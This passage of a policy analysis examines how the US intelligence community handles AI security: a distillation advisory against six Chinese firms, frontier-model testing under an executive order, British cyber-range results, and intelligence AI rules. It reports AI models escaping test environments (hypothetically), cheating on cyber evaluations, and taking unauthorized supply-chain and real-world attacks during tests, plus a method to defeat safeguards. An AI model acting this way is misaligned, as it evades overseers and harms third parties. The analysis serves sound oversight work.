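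A company's consent eases the legal limits on what intelligence agencies may collect about it. For example, a willing company can show the NSA its network logs. It might still hesitate, because foreign customers may distrust a supplier that works closely with American intelligence, and executives may worry about what else the agencies will notice. But a private security team has little chance of holding off a determined foreign intelligence service by itself. Mahmood expects that Chinese methods of stealing American AI, at their most extreme, would involve substantial support from China's national security apparatus.

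ODNI's National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which sets counterintelligence priorities, seems the natural place for the Director's share of this work. Congress wrote the center into law, and Clayton answered "Yes" when the Senate Intelligence Committee asked whether he would maintain it and ODNI's other statutory offices. But Section 4(c) doesn't mention the center, and its work on AI is hard to see from outside. It might contribute most by settling questions that no single agency can settle for the others, such as whether AI companies should get more of the limited supply of counterintelligence officers than shipyards or drug makers.

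### The distillation advisory

On September 8, 2026, NSA, together with the FBI and CISA, issued the government's most detailed public warning about the theft of American AI. The warning did not come from the Director's office. Of the three agencies, only CISA is wholly outside the intelligence community.

The three agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from American frontier models since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the main models of four American companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* set out the allegations company by company:

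| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organized campaigns against all four model families since late 2024, with prompts designed to draw out the models' hidden reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges since mid-2025, with data from Claude Fable 5 going into its Kimi-K3 model |
| Alibaba | Use of Claude and GPT-5 outputs in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | A switch to a newly released Claude model within 24 hours; an attempt to convince the coding tool Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product |
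| StepFun | Pools of employee accounts, used to extract reasoning and coding skill |
| Z.AI | Extraction of billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and other American developers restrict access from China, so Chinese companies allegedly hid their identities. Resellers known as "transfer stations" offered cheap access and removed identifying data. Other requests came through fraudulent accounts with similar registration and payment details. When an American company blocked one route, the traffic automatically moved to another. Some accounts sent thousands or millions of questions on a single topic. The hidden reasoning was especially valuable because a model trained on it learns how to work through problems as well as the answers.

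The case that large-scale extraction took place looks fairly strong, because the allegations are specific and American companies can see unusual traffic in their own records. The agencies also cited industry reports of proxy networks that ran tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts at once. Their case against the Chinese government is weaker. They wrote that the accused companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls short of saying the government ordered the work. SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated it.

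The agencies called DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, and several of the American models on the agencies' list, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after that. DeepSeek could only have used their outputs in later versions. Only data extracted in 2024 could have contributed to the original V3, and the alleged campaign had barely begun by then.

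Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reported that the embassy had responded to earlier accusations by saying that Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property.

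AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, and the agencies accepted that this is legitimate. They objected to false accounts, evasion of regional blocks, and use on a vast scale that broke the owners' terms. The embassy's reported replies do not address those details. Still, breaking a supplier's terms of use is ordinarily a contract dispute, and copying a model's answers may not be the same kind of wrong as copying its weights, although the word "theft" implies that it is.

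It is less clear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. According to CyberScoop, the three agencies called it the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. SecureWorld reads their advisory as making a weaker claim, that distillation explains at least part of the companies' apparent efficiency. Just Security puts China's average lag behind the United States at about seven months since 2023, and says the gap has lasted partly because the United States has more computing power. Because that average covers several years, it cannot show whether distillation has recently sped up China's progress.

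An American company can tell from its records what left its servers, but not how much a Chinese model learned from it. To find out, one would have to see the Chinese training data or compare versions of a model trained with and without the American outputs. Engineers at the Chinese laboratories may have made that comparison, so this is a good question for the agencies to pursue under section 4(e). If distillation is the main cause, blocking it could widen the gap considerably. If it is a minor one, Chinese laboratories would soon make up the loss, and American officials would do better to concentrate on chips.

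The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that the stakes are rising because Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distill, just as AI is starting to speed up AI research. Others doubt that the government can do much about distillation. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, did not expect the plans Washington announced in the spring to frighten Chinese laboratories.

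The September advisory gave American companies more practical help, including signs of suspicious accounts to watch for. The agencies also suggested that companies secretly give suspected distillers subtly worse answers. The Next Web points out that some of those suspects will be ordinary customers, who will have no way of knowing. The agencies also called on competing companies to share what they find, but SecureWorld notes that they did not specify who would bring the companies together or what legal protection they would have. The partnerships under section 4(c) could provide a meeting place, but they could not change the law on what competitors may tell each other.

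### Who warns the President about an American model?

The hypothetical American model described earlier escaped from its test environment with no foreign government involved. If the same thing had happened in a laboratory in Shenzhen, section 4(e) would make it a priority, the agencies could spy on the laboratory, and the Director could tell the President the next morning. Section 4(e) does not apply to an American model, and nothing else in the published text of NSPM-11 makes anyone responsible for warning the President about a private American company's model.

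The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to cover unintentional failures and technical malfunctions, but none of its published provisions uses the term. A classified annex due in early September may use it.

Several people and agencies could still give the warning. The company's chief executive could call the White House, although in this case the executives have chosen not to. The FBI could raise the matter if it found signs of a crime. CISA might hear from a hospital or power company whose network the model had entered, but its staff might mistake the intrusion for ordinary hacking. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation might recognize the model's behavior if the company had let the center test that model. Each would have part of the information, and none of the laws and orders described so far gives any of them the job of combining it. The intelligence agencies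 had a similar problem with terrorism before 2001.

There is a reasonable case for giving the job to the Director. Other departments must already share national security information with him, his analysts are used to incomplete evidence, and he sees the President regularly. He may already pass on such a warning once the government lawfully has the facts.

The main argument against it is that it would draw intelligence agencies further into the affairs of American companies. It could also undermine the partnerships under section 4(c), since a company that asked for help against spies might become the subject of an intelligence report. Congress has been cautious about domestic intelligence before. In 2004 it gave the new National Counterterrorism Center the leading role in analyzing intelligence on terrorism, but excluded intelligence exclusively about domestic terrorists. The 2026 assessment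 discusses lone attackers based in the United States, but it connects them to foreign ideologies and propaganda.

A foreign connection might also appear after the escape. If the model broke into a hospital network in Germany, German investigators might trace the attack and tell their American counterparts. The Director could then learn of an accident in California from the German government before the company had told anyone in the US government.

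The partnerships might help more directly. An exercise to test whether a spy could steal a model's weights from a data center would also test some of the routes by which a model could get out on its own. Government specialists who took part might notice that the company's controls were poor, or that it had failed to report an earlier incident. But section 4(c) does not require companies to disclose accidents, and a company has less reason to volunteer the more it has to hide.

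Clayton has had another way to reach the President since October. As head of the Super Intelligence Force, he can raise a purely domestic danger with Trump without presenting it as intelligence. A future Director would have that option only if the President also put them in charge of AI policy.

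## Who tests frontier models before release

The federal government's main program for testing frontier models before release comes from section 3 of Executive Order 14409. Companies join voluntarily, and the Director of National Intelligence has no assigned role in it.

### How section 3 works

When Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, he gave officials 60 days to produce two things. One was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The other was a voluntary framework through which companies could let the government examine their models early. The text on the White House site divides the work as follows:

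| Official | Designing the tests and the framework | Deciding which models are covered |
|---|---|---|
| Director of the NSA | Shares the lead, on behalf of the Secretary of Defense | Decides |
| Director of CISA | Shares the lead, on behalf of the Secretary of Homeland Security | Consulted |
| Secretary of the Treasury | Shares the lead | Not named |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted, on behalf of the White House chief of staff | Consulted |
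| President's assistant for science and technology | Consulted | Consulted |
| Director of NIST | Consulted, on behalf of the Secretary of Commerce | Not named |
| Other Defense Department representatives | Not named | Consulted "as appropriate" |
| Director of National Intelligence | Not named | Not named |

The testing relies on a benchmark, a set of tasks that testers give to many models to compare the results. Both the benchmark and the threshold for a covered frontier model are secret. The secrecy makes some sense, because a company that knew the tasks could train its model to do well or badly on them, and an attacker could use tasks based on real weaknesses in government networks.

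The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, right after a clause about determining the threshold. The phrase could mean that he sets the threshold, rules on each model, or both.

A company that takes part can first ask whether a model it is still developing qualifies. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The company and the government can also jointly choose those partners, who get it early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft called for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), and the White House dropped a stricter version two weeks before the signing, after industry complained.

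Under the order, the 30 days end when the first trusted partner gets the model, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no minimum time between the partner getting the model and the later public launch.

The "covered frontier model" label is partly a recommendation to use the model. In section 2, Trump told CISA to help other agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". He gave rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. The government can therefore want a community bank to have the same model that the NSA wants to examine early because of its risks.

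If the NSA's director is concerned about a model, section 3 lets him share the test results with its developer, but not delay the release or demand changes. The clause against mandatory licensing, section 3(c), limits only section 3. Other departments keep any powers they have over AI companies under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one ten days later.

### What influence the Director keeps

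Trump assigned the NSA's share of the work to the Secretary of Defense, "through the Director of NSA", so the NSA's director does this work for the Pentagon. Section 5 of the order preserves agency heads' existing legal powers, so the Director of National Intelligence keeps his access to the test results and his say over the NSA's priorities.

The Director of National Intelligence can also supply evidence. Suppose a new model scores just below the threshold, and the Director's analysts learn that Russian hackers have had unusual success with its predecessor. The NSA's director might then conclude that the threshold is too high.

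If the Director of National Intelligence thought the NSA had misjudged a model, he would have to persuade the NSA's director, the Secretary of Defense or the President. His power to direct intelligence work would be an awkward basis for telling the NSA what to conclude about an American company's product, and his power to block a candidate to lead the NSA helps only when the job is open.

### The Mythos episode

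Nine days after Trump signed the order, Senator Mark Warner said at a Banking Committee hearing that Mythos, an Anthropic model released only to selected users, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director.

The Senate Banking Committee's official hearing page, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses: a lawyer from a technology trade group and researchers from the Hudson Institute, the American Enterprise Institute and AI Now. None represented the government, so none could confirm or correct what Warner had heard from Rudd. The page has no transcript. Warner's wording comes from an Associated Press story that SecurityWeek published as *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government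 Systems, Official Says*.

In that story, an anonymous US official gave a more modest account. Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems through Project Glasswing, the company's program for securing critical software. The official said the model identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) stresses that this was a red-team exercise and that no outsider had broken in. According to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, the NSA was also scanning its own systems with Mythos and was reportedly impressed by the model's speed in early trials.

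Warner's statement that Mythos "broke into" systems goes further than the official would confirm. The public evidence supports the weaker claim that Mythos quickly found flaws in some classified systems, which it could have done without breaking into them. The evidence does not show how many systems the testers tried, how serious the flaws were or how much access the model had at the start. The NSA could clarify these points, but it declined to comment.

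More than 100 security experts, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, wrote to the administration to object to a government order that had cut off their access to Anthropic's latest models. They said Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and many said they regularly used other models for the same work. The signatories had an interest in the outcome, and they were not assessing the classified tests. Their point is a good argument against singling out one company, but not for worrying less, because if several models can do what Mythos does, more people can misuse that skill.

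### A framework the public has not seen

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework is not classified but that the White House would not publish it. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News, and in mid-October, when Conner (2026) listed the unanswered questions in *The Many Open Questions*. These include which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. By then, members of Congress had begun to press the White House for its testing criteria.

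The administration has not announced which companies take part. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. On August 4, the National Cyber Director's office met representatives of more than ten companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Gao (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Their attendance does not show that they agreed to hand over models. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies had joined, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

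The NSA has reason to want that access, since a month of exclusive use of the world's best hacking model would help it break into foreign systems as well as defend American ones. The order provides for limits on how the government may use a company's model, but they presumably appear in the framework or in agreements with each company, so the public cannot check how strict they are.

One leaked detail is that the framework exempts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, according to three people who spoke to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. These models lag behind the best closed ones, but not by long. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute found that two leading open models were about as skilled at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier (*Updates on AISI's work*).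 It cautioned that open models might not repeat the most recent jumps in closed models' abilities.

The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds alone. A company can withdraw a closed model or change its safeguards after release, but it cannot recall an open model that people have already downloaded, so the weeks before release matter most for an open model. But many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA. A rule that applied only to American open models might push users toward Chinese ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argues that open models improve security because defenders can use them too.

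### How voluntary is it?

In the order's first section, Trump attributes America's lead in AI to its talent and to his refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Dahlkamp and colleagues say the administration is trying to contain the security risks without losing the technology race to China.

There are also practical arguments for a voluntary scheme. Officials could design one in 60 days, whereas a licensing system would need an act of Congress. Companies that take part may get the NSA's assessment of their models, which few private testers could match. Companies may also be more open with a tester that cannot block their products.

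The obvious weakness of voluntary testing is that a company can opt out when it most fears the result. In July, Sen. Mark Warner proposed a law that would make secure testing mandatory for the most advanced models. He argued that the government cannot treat a frontier model like "an ordinary software update", according to his office's *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026). Gao reports that Anthropic goes further and wants the government to be able to block the release of high-risk models. OpenAI wants Congress to set a single national standard, and Google has proposed an independent body, under federal supervision, to verify voluntary safety audits. So at least these three companies don't regard federal standards in themselves as a threat to innovation, although each might expect to do well under the version it proposes.

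Other critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls it a system of "soft compliance" in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk. The full title of Conner's article includes the phrase "De Facto AI Model Licensing System."

On June 12, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer, though it said the government's concern did not justify the order. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials sometimes had to approve each customer's access individually.

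Neither step relied on section 3, so neither breached the promise in section 3(c). But a company deciding whether to show the NSA its next model will surely remember both. The scheme may therefore be close to compulsory for the few companies that already worry the White House and optional for everyone else. That is a problem if the next dangerous model comes from a company nobody in Washington has been watching.

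### Who checks the NSA's verdict?

The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit policy group, accepts the order's goals but objects to how officials make the decisions. It interprets the order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. According to the group's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), no qualified expert outside the process could catch a mistake. The group also objects that the order contains no criteria for trusted partners, so a bank or power company cannot tell whether it qualifies for early access, and a rival that is left out cannot tell why.

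To address the first problem, the group wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers do specialized research for the government under long-term agreements. They have secure buildings and suitable staff, and the group argues that they have no stake in the result because they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

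The centers would be independent of the AI companies but much less independent of the Defense Department, which contracts with the centers and includes the NSA. They could catch a technical error but would be less likely to contradict the NSA publicly, especially when the tests are classified. Their review would also take time, and the government has at most 30 days with a covered model before its first release to other partners.

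The group's other proposal is easier to defend. Under it, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what the partners do. Officials could explain what makes a hospital or utility eligible without revealing anything about the tests. Early access gives a company a commercial advantage because it can repair its systems before attackers get the same tool. Published criteria would make it harder for officials to give that advantage to friends.

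### What the British tests found

Britain publishes some results from its own testing. Its AI Security Institute, a government research body, runs models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for attack exercises. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range based on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

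The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. On December 1, the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

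The conditions favored the models because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave them a head start. The testers had also switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse to help with hacking, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results. A spy who stole the weights might, since he could try to remove the safeguards. In February the institute had described an automated way to defeat the safeguards of even the best-defended systems. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December results by warning organizations to reassess their resilience.

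The British work also shows why a fixed threshold will become outdated. The White House was worried enough about GPT-5.6 in June to restrict its release, and within months the model's successors could do something GPT-5.6 Sol could not do at all. If officials set the threshold at the level of GPT-5.6, most new frontier models will probably exceed it before long, and the label will no longer help the NSA decide which models need the closest attention.

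The institute found that models do better when testers let them use more computing power, so the NSA could place the same model above or below its threshold depending on how much it allows. The institute also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A tester who reads only the scores may not be able to tell whether a model broke into the network or found a way around the exercise.

### What a hacking test misses

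The most capable general-purpose models tend to be good at many things, so a cyber threshold may catch most of the models that could also help someone make a biological weapon. But section 3 does not require the NSA to test what a covered model knows about pathogens or whether it could build specialized biological software. In October, the British institute tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will offer less protection.

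Loss of control is harder to test because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. A benchmark can show that a model can break into a network when told to, but for control it matters more whether the model would do so unasked. In September, the institute reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on the software supply chain (the outside code and services that programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

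Testing can itself cause accidents. During a routine cyber evaluation by the institute in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. OpenAI and Anthropic also confirmed last summer that their agents had broken into other parties' systems during tests. The hypothetical escape described earlier could have happened during a test before the company offered its model to the government, in which case the 30 days of access would have come too late to prevent it.

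In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation comes closest to filling these gaps. As the US AI Safety Institute, it joined the British institute in testing an Anthropic model and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. The department renamed it in June 2025 and told it to work with companies on voluntary agreements and to evaluate risks including biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. In July 2026, the center and the British institute found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was behind the leading closed American models in cyber skill.

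Despite that experience, the center has a limited role in the new process. Its parent agency, NIST, advises on the design of the tests but is not listed among those the NSA's director consults about which models are covered. The center cannot make a company submit a model, and section 3 does not require anyone to test for biological misuse or loss of control. Agencies have separate rules for testing the AI they buy, but those rules do not cover models that a company releases to the public without selling them to the government.

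Britain's AI Security Institute says it has tested more than 30 frontier systems since 2023, covering chemistry and biology as well as hacking. It also studies whether models would sabotage safety research or copy themselves. Like the American center, it depends on companies' cooperation. Conner leaves open whether the unpublished framework stops American companies from sharing unreleased models with foreign governments. If it does, some of the most thorough government testing for dangers other than hacking could begin only after the models are in use.

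## Rules for the intelligence agencies' own use of AI

The Director has no assigned role in testing models before companies release them, but has much more authority once an intelligence agency wants to use one. Congress has told the Director to set rules for how the intelligence community buys, tests and runs AI. The rules apply to the agencies, but they also affect the companies that sell AI to them.

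### What Congress requires

The main statute is section 3334m of Title 50, which Congress passed in 2022 and expanded in 2023 and 2025. The version in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, which predates the latest changes, requires the Director to set policies for buying, developing and using AI, review them every year, and give the agencies guidance on budgeting for AI. The policies should "accelerate and increase" AI adoption and be consistent with ODNI's principles of AI ethics. Congress did not specify what the Director should do when those aims conflict, for example when a promising model needs another six months of testing.

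The 2023 additions are more concrete and require the Director's guidelines to cover how agencies monitor a model's performance, when they should retrain or retire it, how auditors should examine it, and when to test whether an attacker could tamper with it. The guidelines must also cover effects on other systems. For example, the NSA might retrain a translation model that then spells some foreign names differently. Analysts at another agency who search the translations by name could miss a message unless someone has kept track of who depends on the model.

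In Public Law 119-60, the defense act of December 2025, the U.S. Congress (2025) included four sections on AI in the intelligence community:

| Section | Main requirements | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| 6601 | Publish guidance on protecting AI from theft by foreign governments | Director of the NSA |
| 6602 | Appoint a chief AI officer at each agency; track how well AI performs; share reusable code and models, including weights; offer model contract terms | Agency heads, their AI officers and the intelligence community's chief information officer |
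| 6603 | Apply AI policies to public models on classified systems; set testing standards | The Director and the intelligence community's chief AI officer |
| 6604 | Write rules for removing DeepSeek from national security systems | The Director |

Section 6603 probably matters most for frontier models. Under the amended U.S. Code section, the Director must apply his policies "to the greatest extent possible" to publicly available models that agencies run on classified systems. Without Section 6603, an agency might have argued that these models need less scrutiny than systems built for intelligence work.

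The testing standards must be proportionate to a model's risk and must cover safety, fairness, lawfulness and "trustworthiness" as well as performance. Congress gave translation and recognizing objects in images as examples of common uses. For both, testers can count a model's mistakes by checking its output against known answers. Such a test is much harder to write for trustworthiness, or for an AI agent that plans a hacking operation.

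The DeepSeek rules were due in February 2026. They also cover systems that contractors run for the agencies, with exceptions for research and national security, so an NSA analyst can still study DeepSeek. They do not cover products from the five other companies that the NSA, FBI and CISA accused of distillation in September.

The Director may find some of these rules hard to enforce. Section 3334m contains no penalty for an agency that ignores his policies, so he would have to use his influence over the agency's budget or take the matter to its department head or the President. The contract terms are weaker still, because agencies only have to consider them.

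Congress may add to these provisions. In July 2026, the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would establish a chief AI officer for the intelligence community, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The post already exists under the Director's directive, but a statute would stop a future Director from abolishing it. The bill would also significantly increase funding for access to frontier models, including for cyber operations, according to ExecutiveGov.

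### Biden's memorandum and the Director's directive

President Joe Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on October 24, 2024, to govern the use of AI in national security. A companion framework restricted some uses of AI and set minimum practices for managing its risks. Biden also relied on NIST for voluntary testing of frontier models and pressed for shared international norms, according to *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (2026), by Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon.

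ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive usually called ICD 505, applied these limits to the intelligence agencies. Avril Haines, Biden's Director of National Intelligence, signed it on January 17, 2025, three days before Trump returned to office. Congress's deadline for the Director's AI policies had passed almost four weeks earlier, although other policies may have met part of the requirement.

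ICD 505 turns the statute's broad instructions into rules for daily work:

- Agencies must list their AI models in a shared registry and audit their AI periodically.
- Intelligence officers remain responsible for conclusions they reach with AI, and must be able to reject what it recommends.
- Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational needs prevent it.
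- If a model could reveal secrets it has seen, its output normally takes the highest classification of any of them.
- An agency must give at least 30 days' notice of an expected change to its AI that could seriously disrupt another agency's work.

Haines also required the intelligence community's chief AI officer to adopt a risk framework that included, at a minimum, NSM-25's restrictions and practices. The directive lets agencies waive the minimum practices but does not give them the same power over the restrictions. An agency normally has three days to report a waiver to the chief AI officer, so ODNI may learn of it only after the agency has started using it. The directive does not explicitly provide for a veto.

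ICD 505 also requires the chief AI officer to set up procedures for sharing information within the intelligence community and with the Defense Department when a contractor's AI shows safety risks. If the CIA found out that the hypothetical company selling it one model had hidden the escape of another, it could use those procedures to warn other agencies that buy from the company. But ICD 505 does not require the company to tell the CIA about the escape.

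The Director might be able to narrow that gap. He sets minimum documentation requirements for AI that the agencies buy, and he could encourage the agencies to write contracts that require companies to disclose serious accidents promptly. Like his security standards for contractors, this requirement would bind only companies that chose to sell to the agencies.

### What changed under Trump

Trump replaced NSM-25 on June 5, 2026, with NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). Section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", but its effect on ICD 505 is unclear.

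Haines based the directive on the National Security Act, the law that created section 3334m, and Executive Order 12333, so it has a legal basis apart from NSM-25. After Trump signed NSPM-11, ODNI still listed the directive, and the official page for the *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* still listed Biden's companion framework. Websites often lag behind policy, though, so these listings are weak evidence that agencies still follow either document.

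ICD 505 refers to NSM-25's restrictions without repeating them, so government lawyers could argue either that the restrictions ended with the memorandum or that they survive if the chief AI officer had already written them into the agencies' risk framework. Clayton could settle the question by reissuing the directive. Trump also ordered agencies to update their policies once officials had issued the new guidance that the memorandum called for.

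The published text of NSPM-11 prohibits agencies, in general terms, from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. The last prohibition adds little because it covers only surveillance that was already illegal. A classified annex may contain more specific limits.

Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for dependence on single suppliers. Even so, Horowitz sees more continuity than change, because both presidents made people in the chain of command accountable for how agencies use AI. Nguyen emphasizes a shift in testing. He says the government now does more of it in-house and makes reliability a term of its contracts. The shift may be smaller for the intelligence agencies, because section 3334m already required the Director of National Intelligence to set testing policies, and a presidential memorandum cannot repeal a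 statute.

### The 90-day and 120-day tasks

Trump gave officials until September 3, 2026, for some of the work in NSPM-11 and until October 3 for the rest. These are the main items that concern the Director, apart from the partnerships to protect companies:

| Due | Task | The Director's part |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | A policy for governing AI in national security systems | May advise as head of ODNI |
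| September 3 | A plan for more computing power, including secure data centers and a test range | Works with the White House offices that write it |
| October 3 | Faster purchasing of the most advanced models from several suppliers | Shares the task with the Secretary of Defense and other department and agency heads |
| October 3 | Exchanges through which agencies can share data and models | Shares the task with the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the NSA |
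| October 3 | A training course on AI | Shares the lead with the Secretary of Defense |
| October 3 | A joint strategy for AI risk, with minimum security practices | Shares the lead with the Secretary of Defense and the NSA |
| October 3 | Common testing methods | Submits them with the Secretary of Defense, who acts through the NSA |

Outsiders cannot easily tell which items officials delivered. The memorandum does not require officials to announce when they finish, and the White House reviews the risk strategy and testing methods before any publication. Some of the methods may also be classified. Clayton had little time, since he took office one month before the first deadline and two months before the second.

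The order on purchasing is meant to close the gap between the models the public can use and those available to intelligence officers. Frontier models change so fast that an agency with a slow approval process may approve a model that its developer has already replaced. Buying from several companies also makes an agency less vulnerable if one of them fails, raises its prices or refuses some kinds of work. But every extra model needs testing, and few people can test frontier models well.

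If the agencies used common testing methods, the NSA could rely on the CIA's tests of a model and concentrate on testing it for the NSA's special uses. The Director would still have to reconcile two sets of instructions. NSPM-11 defines reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability, but Congress also requires tests of fairness and transparency, so a method that satisfied only the memorandum would not be enough for the intelligence agencies.

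Controllability, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, is the quality most relevant to loss of control. Testers would have to check that an agency's staff can notice a model going wrong and stop it in time. Staff may find this hard with an AI agent that takes thousands of actions an hour, even if the mechanism for stopping it works.

ODNI had begun related work before Trump signed the memorandum. In March 2026 it was developing a policy framework and standards to speed up adoption of AI for cybersecurity and other technical tools, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). The framework was part of a wider modernization of the agencies' computer systems. CyberScoop reported that Gabbard said in a press release that the modernization had brought "stronger defenses, greater efficiency,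 and real cost savings". Savings on computer systems would not show whether the agencies had tested their AI properly.

### Ending contracts with AI companies

Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 gives the Director leverage over AI companies that sell to the intelligence agencies. For certain sensitive intelligence systems, he must order the termination of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policy. The Secretary of Defense has the same duty for certain military systems. The section also covers subcontractors, so a company could lose intelligence work it does through a larger contractor.

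Officials can end a contract for default, on the grounds that the company is at fault, or for convenience, without assigning fault. They must act within the law. The section lets them make exceptions of up to a year when national security requires it. An agency could use an exception to keep testing a company's models or sharing threat intelligence with it. The agency's head must personally report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

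Most of the policy is instructions to agencies, so it is unclear what a company would have to do to violate it. The clearest standard for suppliers is that no company should be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that government personnel depend on. The passage on ideological bias could also affect suppliers, but the memorandum does not define the term. It also does not provide for a hearing, although a company might be able to challenge a termination under ordinary contract law.

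### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

By Nguyen's account, the dispute began when Anthropic refused to drop two contract limits, which barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon demanded use for "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. The Council on Foreign Relations, which published Nguyen's and Horowitz's analyses days after Trump signed NSPM-11, says the contract clause is aimed at companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. The published wording is narrower, and how far it protects the chain of command depends on what a company does.

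If a company objected to a military operation and switched off its model while analysts were using it to track missiles, the clause would clearly protect the chain of command. Nobody elected the company's executives to make that decision, and people could die because the model stopped working.

Anthropic's limits were terms in a contract, and the government knew about them. A buyer who dislikes such terms can go elsewhere before any commander depends on the product. The best argument for the Pentagon is that soldiers cannot check each supplier's list of permitted missions in the middle of a war, and that a private company should not decide which lawful orders they may carry out. That is a good reason to refuse the contract but a much weaker one for labeling the company a supply-chain risk, since the label could put off other customers as well.

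The limit on surveillance is probably the more important of the two for intelligence agencies. Agencies can lawfully obtain some commercial data about Americans, and a capable model could combine it into detailed profiles of many people at once. Anthropic's contract limited how its customer could use the model for surveillance. ICD 505 instead leaves the matter to the government and requires the chief AI officer to issue guidance on AI that analyzes Americans' information. A supplier that doubted the guidance, or could not see it, might still want its own limit.

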